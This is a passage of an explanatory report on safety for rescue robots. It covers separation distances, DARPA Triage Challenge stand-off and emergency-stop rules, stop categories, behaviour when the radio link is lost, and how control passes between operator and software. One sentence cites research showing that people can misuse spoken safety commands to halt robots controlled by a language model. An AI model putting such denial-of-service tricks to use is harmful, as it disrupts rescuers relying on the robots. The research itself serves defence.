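Once the robot has found someone, it needs some idea of where they will be in a few seconds. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of people built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove among them at up to 0.3 metres per second. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The other two used elaborate models of how people and robots react to each other.

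The robot's predictions of where people would be over the next 4.8 seconds were off by an average of 0.93 to 1.51 metres, depending on the model and the site. Assuming that people would keep walking as they were gave the smallest error at both sites. Teams got slightly less done when the predictions were better. This is partly because very different mistakes can produce the same average error. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of them and end up blocking their way.

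These predictions were made in favourable conditions, with a flat floor and a motion-capture system that gave the robot everyone's position. On a rubble pile, a rescuer may crawl, back out of a hole or jump clear of a sliding slab. An average error of about a metre is already half the distance from people that DARPA sets for ground robots. It is safer to assume the worst case, that the person will walk straight at the robot.

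### Choosing a distance

Engineers who put robot arms next to factory workers make exactly that assumption. They calculate a protective separation distance, the gap at which the robot must begin to stop if it is to be at rest before anyone reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. Sr is how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and Ss is its braking distance. C allows for how far a hand or foot can get past a sensor before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr are margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the person moves at speed vh, and the robot moves at speed vr and takes time Tr to react and Ts to stop, then Sh = vh(Tr + Ts) and Sr = vr × Tr.

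The distance is small for a slow robot arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses an arm that moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. If a person approaches at 0.8 metres per second, the arm brakes steadily, and C and the two margins total 12 centimetres, the distance is about 35 centimetres.

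The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. ISO (2025) has since moved most of that specification into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot cells, where clause 5.14.5 and the binding Annex L cover separation. A rescue-robot maker can borrow the calculation but can't claim to comply with the standard, because it does not cover the hazards of robots on mobile platforms, underground use or places open to the public. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the companion standard for robot manufacturers and finds that the list of excluded environments is new, which makes it more explicit that the standards apply to ordinary factories.

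A robot's stopping distance is calculated the same way in any setting. For example, a ground robot might move at DARPA's limit of 5 metres per second, react in 0.3 seconds and then brake at 3 metres per second squared. It would travel 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 metres before braking and 5² / (2 × 3) ≈ 4.2 metres while braking, so it would need about 5.7 metres to stop. If it must also keep a stand-off distance of at least 2 metres from people, it has to start reacting about 7.7 metres from a casualty who is lying still.

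If a rescuer is walking towards the robot, both of them close the gap. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for such calculations. The robot takes about two seconds to react and stop, and the rescuer covers 3.1 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start reacting when the rescuer is 10.8 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors.

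Loose debris makes braking weaker. The table repeats the calculation for a slower robot and for a surface that halves the braking.

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed to stop | React this far from a still casualty | React this far from an approaching rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 m/s² | 5.7 m | 7.7 m | 10.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 9.8 m | 11.8 m | 17.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 3 m/s² | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
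| 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.6 m | 2.6 m | 4.2 m |

Stopping is even harder on a downhill slope. If grip limits a robot to braking at 3 metres per second squared on level ground, it cannot stop on a downhill slope steeper than about 17 degrees. A walking robot's stopping time also depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* recommends using the longest measured stopping time.

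In rubble, it is often more useful to calculate the robot's maximum speed from how far away it can detect people. Suppose dust limits reliable detection to 4 metres. With a 2-metre stand-off distance and the original brakes, the robot can travel at up to 2.7 metres per second if everyone is still, but only 1.4 if someone may be walking towards it. If it can detect people only within 2 metres, it cannot keep the stand-off distance at any speed. This is normal with half-buried people, whom a robot may not detect until it is almost touching them.

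### DARPA's limits

The Triage Challenge turns these trade-offs into fixed rules. For the 2026 final, DARPA sets a stand-off distance of 2 metres for ground robots. Drones may fly at up to 15 metres per second, and their distance depends on their weight:

| Drone's weight | Stand-off distance |
|---|---|
| Under 175 g | 1 m |
| 175–300 g | 2 m |
| 300 g–5 kg | 6 m |
| Over 5 kg | 10 m |

Teams measure clearance from the nearest part of the robot to the nearest part of the person's body. A drone may not hover directly above a casualty. Heavier drones need more room, partly because they do more damage and partly because they take a long way to stop from full speed. A drone flying at the speed limit of 15 metres per second needs 27 metres to stop, assuming a 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared. Indoors, DARPA allows only drones that weigh up to 300 grams or have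 propeller guards.

DARPA also requires every active robot to report its GPS position one to four times a second, partly to check that it keeps its distance. At full speed, a ground robot moves 5 metres in a second and a drone moves 15. With one report a second, either could come far too close to a casualty and leave between reports, so the robot's sensors and the people watching it have to catch most violations.

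A fixed minimum distance is easy to check, but it doesn't suit narrow passages. A robot cannot get past someone lying in a corridor two metres wide without coming closer than two metres, so under DARPA's rules it has to turn back or find another route. At a real collapse, a commander might reasonably let a light robot creep past at 10 centimetres a second if the only other way to search the next room is to send a firefighter.

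### When the robot has to touch things

A robot that has to climb over debris or push a door open can't keep its distance from everything. DARPA's contest avoids this problem by forbidding robots to clear rubble. The Idaho robot had a partial solution more than twenty years ago.

Bruemmer and colleagues gave their robot guarded motion, in which the operator steers while the robot checks each command against its sensor readings and stops just before a collision. The robot had a laser range finder in front, 17 sonar sensors around its middle and touch-sensitive strips at the front and back. Infrared sensors on top protected its cameras from anything closer than nine inches, and others pointed at the ground ahead to keep it from driving off a landing. With these protections, the operator could steer with less worry about what was just outside the camera's view.

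Because guarded motion prevented all contact, operators had to override it to move chairs and boxes or open doors. Without it, the robot could push too hard, so the designers added a second safeguard. The robot calculated how much unexpected resistance it was meeting by comparing its actual speed with the speed expected from its wheel speed and battery current. Operators could allow gentle contact by setting a limit on this resistance, above which the robot stopped.

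The design lets a person relax one protection for a particular job while keeping another. But the robot measures only how hard something pushes back, so it can't distinguish a jammed door from one with someone lying behind it. If the operator sets the force limit low, the robot stops at every brick, but with a high limit it may push a slab into a casualty. Bruemmer and colleagues call guarded motion "invaluable" at the contest, but they don't compare runs with and without it or report tests of how hard the robot pressed on anything resembling a person.

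Factory standards offer a possible starting point. ISO 10218-2 covers robots that are allowed to touch people, with separate guidance for a brief bump and for clamping someone against a surface. Clamping is the more relevant case in rubble. But the standard assumes that the people around the robot are working adults, and much less force may hurt someone with crushed legs.

### Giving way

A robot can keep the distance the formula requires and still block people by stopping in the only way out. It therefore needs a separate behaviour for giving way, in which it recognises that somebody wants to pass and makes room.

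Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, tested different robot behaviours with 56 people in a video-game simulation of a hotel fire alarm. Each participant had to escape along a 2.2-metre-wide corridor containing four robots. In different trials the robots pulled over to the side or into a niche, moved along the wall towards the exit, froze, or took the shortest path down the middle. The corridor had niches for only half of the participants.

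People preferred robots that pulled over, giving them an average rank of 1.29, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, compared with 2.25 for moving along the wall, 2.91 for freezing and 3.55 for taking the shortest path. With niches to pull into, the robots left a minimum gap of 1.66 metres instead of 0.81. When robots moved along the wall past empty niches, people felt more delayed than in a plain corridor, although their recorded movements did not differ significantly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot that moves purposefully to use the available space.

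This is good evidence that freezing, which the researchers describe as the industry's default, is a poor way for a robot to yield. But it is weak evidence about safety, because participants rated how the robots made them feel and nobody could get hurt. The participants were also young adults from universities, each alone in the corridor with a clear floor. Even the gap of 1.66 metres is less than DARPA's limit.

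Moving early also helps. In *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot changed lanes in a residential hallway when a person was still more than eight metres away. People preferred this to a robot that slowed, stopped or swerved once it was close to them. A robot in a collapsed building will seldom have eight metres of clear view, so it may need another way to learn that someone is coming. This could be a radio message or a tag on the rescuer's jacket, though trapped people and volunteers won't have tags.

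A robot also can't count on people to help avoid collisions. Stratton and colleagues calculated how much each side's movements helped to prevent an approaching collision, and at both sites the robot did more than the people. People cooperated a little in Toulouse, where the robot weighed 227 kilograms, but in Michigan, where it weighed about 25 kilograms, their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. The researchers suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but could not rule out other differences between the sites. Rescuers concentrating on a casualty may well behave like the people in Michigan, and they should be free to do so.

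In rubble, the robot should do all of the yielding, but it needs to be careful about where it goes. The obvious choice is to back up the way it came, since that ground has already held its weight, and wait at the last place wide enough for someone to pass, though this can go wrong if a second rescuer has come up behind it. Moving after hitting someone is also dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misinterpreted the situation and made it pull over when it should have stayed still. A rescue robot that may be touching a person should stop and wait for help, even if it is blocking the passage.

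No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how well robots give way to rescuers on real or simulated rubble. The corridor and hallway studies are the nearest substitutes.

### Letting the robot choose what should interrupt it

Fixed rules such as "stop if a person is within 1.5 metres" work badly when the right response depends on what the robot and the person are doing. One recent approach lets the robot's software write the rules while the robot is operating.

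*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for household robots to stop for people in the middle of an action. A large AI model, the agent, plans the task and hands each part to a faster AI program that moves the robot. Normally the agent gets no new information until that program finishes, and by then someone may have stepped in front of the arm. In the new system, the agent writes a short piece of code, the tripwire, each time it starts an action. While the robot moves, the tripwire uses a small, fast AI model to repeatedly check the camera images, for example for a person who is within 0.6 metres and getting closer. If it detects one, the robot stops before the agent decides whether to wait, back the robot away or carry on. The agent then writes a new tripwire to suit its decision. If it waits, for instance, the new tripwire checks whether the person has left.

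The researchers tested the system in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person blocked the robot's route, moved objects, opened or closed things, or worked nearby. They measured safety as the share of runs without any contact, counting only the 150 scenes that at least one of the compared methods could complete when nobody was there. With the best of four movement programs, the system scored 81.3 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for an agent that could look only between actions. It also completed 38.7 percent of tasks without touching the person, compared with 31.0 percent for that agent.

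The agent had to rewrite its tripwire to stay safe. When it kept its first one for the whole run, safety fell back to 61.3 percent. A simple rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres was the safest, at 86.0 percent, but the robot then completed only 16.1 percent of its tasks. This illustrates the problem with putting safety strictly first, since the robot avoided people mostly by staying still instead of doing its tasks.

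In tests with a real robot arm, a tripwire check took 0.24 seconds on average, while a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds. In each trial, one of the researchers played a person who blocked the arm or moved the object it was reaching for. The system succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 for the agent without tripwires.

A rescue robot could likewise use a quick check to stop it and a slower process to decide what to do next. The safety figures don't carry over to rescue work. The simulated kitchens had no dust or rubble, and the person blocking the robot's route stepped aside once it came within half a metre, which a pinned casualty cannot do. The simulation also paused while the AI models were working, so nobody moved during the quarter of a second that a check takes. A ground robot at DARPA's speed limit would travel 1.2 metres in that time. During the 4.3 seconds the agent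 takes to decide, a rescuer could walk almost 7 metres and find the stopped robot in the way.

The test also counted any contact with the person as a failure, but it did not check whether the robot was pressing on them through something else, as a robot on rubble might. The agent was a large commercial model. DARPA bans internet access during its runs because rescuers often have little or none after a disaster, so a rescue robot would need an agent that can run on site.

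## What happens when someone presses the emergency stop?

If a robot fails to keep clear of people by itself, someone has to stop it. Pressing the emergency stop starts a series of steps, each of which takes time and can fail. A signal has to reach the robot, something on board has to act on it, and the motors have to bring the robot into a state that is safe for that kind of robot in that place.

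### From the button to a standstill

DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2024) describes how DARPA's staff can stop competitors' ground robots by radio at the Triage Challenge. A staff member switches on a handheld transmitter, which is normally silent, and it broadcasts a stop signal 5 to 30 times a second at full power. A nine-gram receiver on each robot picks up the signal and can relay it to other receivers, so it may reach a robot that is out of sight of the transmitter. Each team's receivers have their own encryption key, which protects the team from stray stop signals during a run.

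When the signal arrives, the receiver changes the voltage on one of its pins from low to high. The robot has to keep checking that pin. Once it detects the high voltage, it commands its motor controllers, the electronics that drive the motors, to stop it. The robot must stop completely within 30 seconds of the receiver picking up the signal.

The voltage then stays high even if the transmitter stops transmitting. Engineers call this latching, and it prevents a robot from driving off again as soon as someone releases a button or the signal fades. Someone can clear the latch by pressing a reset button on the receiver or briefly cutting the receiver's power. The robot's computer can also clear it with a command. DARPA forbids teams to use that command in an official run without its permission, because a team could otherwise restart a robot while a staff member was walking up to it.

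One weak point is the robot's computer. The receiver only changes the voltage on a pin, so if the software that checks the pin has crashed, the robot may keep going. The stop system in DARPA's earlier Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground robots, was very similar. Ketchum, a competitor, writes in *Crawler E-stop* that DARPA did not require teams to build their stops in hardware, but thought it prudent to do so for the button on the robot. Ketchum's team built its own system in a hurry because the one it had planned to use could not arrive in time. Ketchum calls it one of the robot's rougher systems, though it worked well.

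Husarion, which makes wheeled robots, uses a separate safety unit to handle crashes of the onboard computer. If the computer stops sending regular messages, the unit immediately stops the motor drivers and latches the emergency stop. The computer can also trigger a stop deliberately by withholding them.

### The three stop categories

Two international standards, IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines and ISO 13850 on emergency stops, classify stops by what happens to the power:

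- **Category 0:** the machine loses motor power immediately, and coasts, drops or comes to rest on its brakes.
- **Category 1:** the machine uses its motors to stop under control, then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the machine stops under control and keeps its power.

Under both standards, an emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power to the motors immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. A motor that still has power can move if its controller fails, and this could injure someone reaching into the machine. Cutting power makes sense for a lathe or a conveyor belt, which stays in place when the power goes off, but many rescue robots don't stay in place without power.

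Spot, a four-legged robot made by the US company Boston Dynamics, has more than one kind of stop. Rescue teams might plausibly use it. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the University of Maryland's team won the Triage Challenge with drones and Spot robots.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, part of the company's documentation for programmers, describes two levels of stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately, much like category 0. In the other, the robot tries to stop and sit down before it cuts the power, which resembles category 1.

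### DARPA's three tiers

DARPA's August 2026 rules require three separate ways to stop a robot, called tiers. The last column of the table shows how far a ground robot could travel in the time the rules allow if it stayed at the contest's speed limit of 5 metres per second.

| Tier | Who triggers it | Which robots need it | Time allowed | Distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the team's wireless stop | Supervisor, operator or safety observer | All | 30 s for a ground robot | 150 m |
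| | | | 60 s to halt every robot in range | 300 m |
| 2: DARPA's wireless stop | DARPA staff | Ground robots | 30 s | 150 m |
| 3: red button on the robot | Anyone who can reach it | Robots over 10 kg | 5 s | 25 m |

A team normally uses its own wireless stop first. It can stop one robot or all of them, from its base station or a portable transmitter. A ground robot must then stay still until an operator resumes manual control, and it must show clearly that it has halted, for example with a red light. Without such a signal, a medic can't tell a stopped robot from one that is about to move.

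DARPA's wireless stop is the backup if the team does not safely stop a robot itself. It halts every ground robot, and the ones that were not causing the problem can then restart. DARPA originally designed it so that staff could walk onto the course after a run and collect the robots safely.

The red emergency stop button must be unobstructed, measure at least 25 millimetres across, and stay pressed until someone twists it. Drones in the contest don't need one because they may weigh at most 9 kg.

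The distances in the table are worst cases. The rules also require ground robots to stop moving immediately, and a robot with the reaction time and brakes assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example would halt in 5.7 metres. But a robot that slowed down evenly over the full 30 seconds could still comply, even though it would travel 75 metres.

A robot that kept moving steadily for the full 30 seconds would have to travel at less than 7 centimetres per second to stop within the 2-metre stand-off distance. If it stopped within the five seconds allowed for the red button, it could travel at 40 centimetres per second.

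The time limits therefore can't be there to prevent collisions, because a stop is often too late even with good brakes. If a safety observer takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, a robot at the speed limit travels 5 metres before it starts braking and 10.7 metres in total. Slower robots also need room to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for a four-legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and more on slopes or uneven floors.

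Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may supplement other protections but not replace them. At close range, people have to rely on the robot's sensors and a low speed limit. The stop is more useful when the robot is still some distance away, for example if it has left its search area and is heading for a treatment tent. It can also limit the harm after contact by halting a robot that is pushing a slab towards someone or dragging a cable wrapped around their leg.

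A fire brigade that wants to buy a robot should therefore ask for measurements of how long the robot takes to stop after someone presses the button, and how far it travels in that time, both at top speed and on a slope. DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2026) calls for videos of every stop working on each type of robot, although teams can reuse videos that DARPA accepted for an earlier workshop if the robot did well there and has not changed. Videos of the wireless stops must show the robot and the stop controls at the same time, so viewers can see how long the robot takes to respond. However, the guide does not specify the robot's speed, the slope of the ground or the distance to the transmitter.

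### Safe states for wheels, legs and rotors

A wheeled or tracked robot is easiest to stop on level ground. Once it has halted, cutting power to its motors won't make it fall over and makes it less likely to move unexpectedly. On a slope, it may roll unless it has brakes that engage when the power goes off. On a heap of loose bricks, it may slide whether or not its motors have power.

A legged robot uses its motors to hold itself up. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot will drop if its motors lose power abruptly, and encourages programmers to make it sit before cutting power. A falling robot could land on a casualty or the medic beside them.

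Sitting down is also a movement, though. The robot needs reasonably flat ground to sit on, and if it is standing over someone's arm, it will put its weight on the arm. In that case, the robot should stand still with the power on until somebody can move the person or steady the robot.

DARPA's wireless stop has to allow for this because it halts all of a team's ground robots at once. If it cut their power, stopping one stray robot could make every legged robot on the course fall over, including any that had been standing safely next to casualties. A DARPA change log from June 2026 records new guidance that the stop should halt a ground robot's movement without powering it down. The August rules describe the stop as "a system pause not a system shut down" and specify that it should not cause robots that need power to stand to fall.

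A paused robot still has live motors, so a staff member who walks up to it is relying on its software to keep it still. Pausing is close to a category 2 stop, which the machinery standards do not accept as an emergency stop. The safest procedure is probably to pause the robot, check that nobody is underneath, make it sit down, and only then cut the power and touch it.

Spot has a red emergency stop button at the back that cuts power to its motors, according to *E-Stop*, documentation from DroneDeploy, whose software works with the robot. A rescuer who presses it while Spot is standing should expect the robot to fall. That may be worthwhile if a leg is pinning someone against a wall, but anyone who can wait should let the robot sit first.

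A drone falls if it loses power, so the team's wireless stop tells it either to hover until someone takes over or to fly back to its launch point. But if the propellers are already touching someone, cutting the power is usually safer, because a light drone falling a few centimetres does less harm than spinning blades.

A drone that responds to a stop by hovering or flying home has not fully stopped. The person who pressed stop may not expect it to fly home across the site, possibly over other people. DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2025) required a drone to come to rest within 60 seconds of the stop, whether it hovered or flew home first. The 2026 rules no longer include this requirement, but they still require a team to be able to make all its robots in radio range motionless within 60 seconds. Someone may have to land a hovering drone to meet that limit.

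### When the radio link fails

A wireless stop does nothing if the signal doesn't reach the robot. DARPA's time limits for wireless stops apply only to robots in radio range, but robots are most likely to be out of range deep inside a building, where the crew can't see them either.

Engineers can design a robot to stop when it receives a signal or when it stops receiving one. DARPA's wireless stop uses the first design. The receiver's pin starts low and changes only if a stop signal arrives, so a robot that goes out of range keeps going. The transmitter is silent until someone needs it, so the crew has no continuous evidence that it would work. In the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA extended the signal's reach with radio gates placed along the course. According to DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019), the gates normally tracked passing robots, but in an emergency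 they would all broadcast the stop signal at full power. In a collapsed building, rescuers would have to install relays as they go to extend the signal this way.

Spot's stop service turns off the robot's motor power if a timer runs out. To keep resetting the timer, one or more programs, for example on the operator's tablet, must regularly check in with the robot. At each check-in, the robot sends a number, and the program must return it with every binary digit flipped. A program that has frozen or is just repeating an old message cannot give the right answer, so the robot will not reset the timer.

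How well this protects people depends on the settings. The time limit for the main check-in can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours. Since version 3.3 of the software, the robot can also run without the service. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the robot has the service and how it is set up.

A short time limit on lost contact causes false stops. Suppose a robot expects two check-ins a second and loses a fifth of them at random inside a building. If it stops after three misses in a row, it will stop about 46 times an hour. If it waits for six misses, it will stop about once every three hours, but after a real loss of contact it will keep moving for an extra 1.5 seconds, or 1.5 metres at 1 metre per second. Real signals tend to fail for longer stretches, such as when a robot turns a corner, so waiting a little longer prevents fewer false stops than this calculation implies.

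A drone that loses contact indoors has no good option. If it tries to return to its launch point, it may climb to a set height and fly straight back using GPS, a routine designed for open sky. Inside a building, a ceiling blocks the climb and there is little or no GPS signal.

Hovering keeps the drone off anyone lying below and gives the radio link time to recover. But the drone must hold its position without GPS, which is hard when dust obscures its cameras' view or its own airflow bounces off nearby walls. A hovering drone can also block a corridor at head height, and it must still land when its battery runs low.

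Landing in place, as DARPA advises for small drones indoors, avoids a blind flight home and saves battery power. But the drone could injure anyone lying underneath, and once it has landed on the course it may not take off again during that run, so a radio dropout of a few seconds could put it out of action for up to half an hour. As a compromise, the drone could hover for a few seconds in case contact returns, then land where its camera shows clear floor.

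For its indoor flights, DARPA keeps at least one square metre just inside every doorway free of casualties so that drones have somewhere safe to hover, but in a real building someone may be lying there.

DARPA's rule for outdoor drones is almost the opposite. After a stop command, a drone not meant to enter buildings must not land where it is unless its operator tells it to. There may be people below, and the way home is usually clear. A drone that searches both outside and inside a building would ideally change its response when it enters or leaves the building.

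The rules on lost contact cover only drones. A ground robot can usually stand still, but if it has stopped in the only way out, nobody can move it by radio. It could instead retrace its route until it regains a signal. This would probably work in an empty tunnel, but nobody could stop the robot remotely while it was moving. If rescuers are following the robot, it is better for it to stay where it is and signal its position with a light or a sound.

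### Who may stop a robot, and who may restart it

In the Triage Challenge, a team's supervisors, operators and safety observers are allowed to trigger its wireless emergency stop. Medics are not on the list, although they work among the robots. Their phones show where the casualties are and how badly they are hurt, but the rules do not require the app to have a stop button. A medic who sees a robot heading for a casualty has to shout to someone else or get close enough to press the button on the robot, if it has one. DARPA's spotters reduce this danger in the contest, but on real rubble the person kneeling next to the casualty may be the only one who can see the problem.

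There is a good case for letting almost anyone stop a robot but only a few people restart it. Seeing danger is enough to justify a stop, but whoever restarts the robot has to know what went wrong and that everybody is out of the way. DARPA's rules apply this principle by allowing only the team's supervisor to authorise and carry out the reset after a safety observer stops a robot. In some rounds, though, the supervisor sits in a tent away from the launch area and communicates with the crew by radio, so the supervisor should ask someone who can see the robot before restarting it.

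The Subterranean Challenge was stricter. DARPA's 2021 *SubT Challenge Finals Rules* required a robot on the course to remain inactive for the rest of the run if a safety observer stopped it. A team could reset its wireless stop only if the supervisor had triggered it. This kept teams from restarting a dangerous robot too soon, but a robot that an observer stopped by mistake was also out for the rest of the run.

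How sure an observer should be before pressing the button depends on how much is lost if the stop is needless. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the loss from a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + H). If H is much larger than C, this threshold is roughly C / H, so halving C roughly halves how sure the observer needs to be.

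Suppose 30 minutes of a run remain. Under the 2021 rules, a false stop by a safety observer loses all 30 minutes of that robot's work. If the robot can restart after two minutes, the loss is 15 times smaller, and the observer can reasonably press the button on a much weaker suspicion. People don't do this calculation on a rubble pile, but someone who knows that pressing the button will disable the robot for the day will probably hesitate.

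Stopping one robot loses less search time than stopping all of them, but someone has to pick the right one out of as many as ten, perhaps at night. DARPA requires teams with several identical robots to mark them so that people can tell them apart from a distance, for example with coloured tape and lights. If an observer isn't sure which robot is causing trouble, it is safer to stop all the ground robots and identify it afterwards, provided none of them is blocking an escape route.

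A robot may also stop when nobody has asked it to. Rainbow Robotics lists a low battery and a detected fall among the reasons its robot may halt or cut motor power. Voice control adds another risk. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* that people can misuse spoken safety commands to halt robots controlled by a language model.

False stops also tempt crews to weaken the protection. If a poor signal keeps halting a robot in a stairwell, its crew may lengthen the time limit for check-ins or turn them off. The robot will then get more done that day, but it may keep driving the next time it really loses contact.

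## How does a person take control of a robot and give it back?

After a robot has been stopped, someone has to drive it or let it carry on before it can search again. During a takeover, the operator's joystick and the robot's navigation software may both send driving commands to the same motors. Choosing between these commands or combining them is called arbitration. A bad arbitration rule can cause a crash even when both sets of commands are sensible. For example, the operator may steer left around a slab while the software steers right. Either route may be safe, but switching between them halfway can drive the robot into the slab.

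### Choosing whose command counts

The simplest rule gives the human fixed priority: the robot ignores its own navigation software as long as the joystick is sending commands. This is quick and easy to understand, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when the commands stop. The operator may have finished, or may be holding the robot still to listen for tapping. A robot that starts driving again after a second without commands will sometimes leave in the middle of an inspection.

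CoOperator, a design from 2010, applies this kind of priority when one person operates several robots. The software drives the robots that the operator is neglecting, so they don't stand idle, and gives up control of a robot at the operator's first direct command. But it has to distinguish neglect from a deliberate pause, which is hard to do from joystick input alone.

Another approach is to let the operator choose how much the robot does on its own. The Idaho robot at the 2002 contest had four modes. In teleoperation, it did nothing on its own except stop when it lost contact. In safe mode, the operator still steered, but guarded motion prevented collisions, and the robot rejected tasks if it lacked the power or working sensors to do them. In shared mode, the robot navigated by itself within its sensing range of about 6 to 10 metres, and the operator occasionally gave it a general direction,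 often in response to a request from the robot. In full autonomy, the operator only set tasks, such as searching an area circled on a map.

Bruemmer and colleagues report that their most successful contest runs were mostly in shared mode, but they were describing their own entry and had no controlled comparison. The mapping software was not yet working with the rest of the system, so the robot could not plan routes across the whole site, and the operator had trouble remembering where the robot was.

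Some interfaces still let the operator choose the robot's mode. *Hector UI* (2025) describes an interface for rescue and inspection robots in which the operator can drive directly, give higher-level commands or supervise. A supervisor can pause or stop the robot's mission at any time, but must halt it to make a change that the current program doesn't support. Halting delays the mission, but it prevents the robot from following the old plan while the supervisor gives it a new one.

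Software can also blend the two sets of commands instead of choosing between them. In its simplest form, the command that reaches the motors is a weighted average:

command = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × robot's command

In blended control, the weight a runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the software does. Blending works well when their commands nearly agree, such as when the software smooths a shaky turn, but it can fail badly when they differ. If the operator steers 20 degrees left of a slab, the software steers 20 degrees right and a is 0.5, the robot drives straight into the slab. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) cites work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, who found that software that intervenes aggressively and wrongly worsens both performance and users' opinion of it.

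The last main scheme is mixed initiative, in which either the person or the robot may change the mode. Jiang and Arkin (2015) reserve the term for teams in which every member has the authority to intervene and seize control, so a team whose robot can only suggest a change of mode does not qualify. This scheme lets the robot help when its operator is too busy to ask or has lost the radio link.

### Correcting the map instead of the steering

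When a robot can't find a route, its operator usually has to drive it by hand. In *MIOM* (Mixed-Initiative Operational Model, 2016), Gianni, Nardi and colleagues proposed letting the operator correct the information the robot plans with and leave the driving to the robot. The work was part of TRADR, the project that sent robots to Amatrice.

One tracked robot builds a three-dimensional map from laser readings and gives each patch of ground a penalty based on features such as its roughness and distance from obstacles. The planner then looks for a low-penalty route. Gaps in the laser data can make the penalties wrong. The operator can circle a patch on the screen and change its penalty, set waypoints to narrow the search, or draw a path on the map. While the robot is driving, the operator can also lower its top speed or limit how fast it turns, which reduces slipping on stairs.

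The formal model treats mapping, planning and driving as sets of states, with steps from one state to another. An ordinary command triggers one of the robot's own steps, such as "replan". The new kind of command changes the result of a step, such as the cost of a patch.

Ten skilled operators tried the system in a collapsed former hospital at Calambrone, Italy, after training on the interface. The researchers hid dummies in two rooms, placed three hazard signs at random, and counted how often each operator used each button. At first the operators relied on the robot's planners, trying one after another and telling the robot to replan. When the planners kept failing, the operators began to place waypoints and draw paths, which they seldom had to delete. They also often used the stop button and slowed the robot down. Gianni and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators didn't fully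 trust the robot, though going slowly also seems sensible in a collapsed building.

The operators' help also cut the computing time for planning, on maps of up to about 60,000 points. But planning never took more than 3.5 seconds without help, and a person would probably need longer than that to draw the path. The main benefit is getting a route when the planner has failed. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these operators found victims faster, or hit fewer things, than they would have by driving the robot themselves.

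Editing the map also carries a risk that steering doesn't, because mistakes can persist. A hole marked as solid ground stays that way on the map until somebody corrects it, whereas a bad joystick movement ends when the operator lets go.

### When the software can change the mode too

Chiou and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of mixed initiative in a rescue-like setting. Their robot had two modes, teleoperation and autonomous driving to a chosen point. The operator could change the mode with a button, and so could a program called a control switcher.

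The switcher calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, using a map of the building without any unexpected obstacles. It subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error, e, and then smooths the error over time:

E(now) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(previous)

In the first version, the switcher changed the mode whenever E exceeded 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving. The largest possible error, for a robot standing still, was 0.1. If E starts at zero, it takes 20 updates to cross the limit, so a very brief pause has no effect. The researchers chose these values by replaying recordings of earlier runs and matching the moments when human operators had changed the mode.

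In a pilot test, the switcher still intervened far too often. The researchers replaced the single limit with fuzzy logic, which grades an error as small, medium or large, with overlap between the grades. They also stopped the switcher from acting while the robot was reversing, because whoever is driving is probably trying to get it out of a tight spot.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena measuring 11 by 13.5 metres and back. In one area, artificial noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner. In another, the driver had to compare pictures of rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people operated a real robot on one floor of a university building, while they sat elsewhere and saw only its camera feed and map. They had to find stuffed animals and mark them on a floor plan. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. A box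 narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

| Experiment | Who could change the mode | Mean time | Mode changes per run | Workload rating (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator | 419 s | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Simulation | Operator and switcher | 374 s | 13.6 | 33.2 |
| Simulation | Switcher | 392 s | 3.1 | 28.9 |
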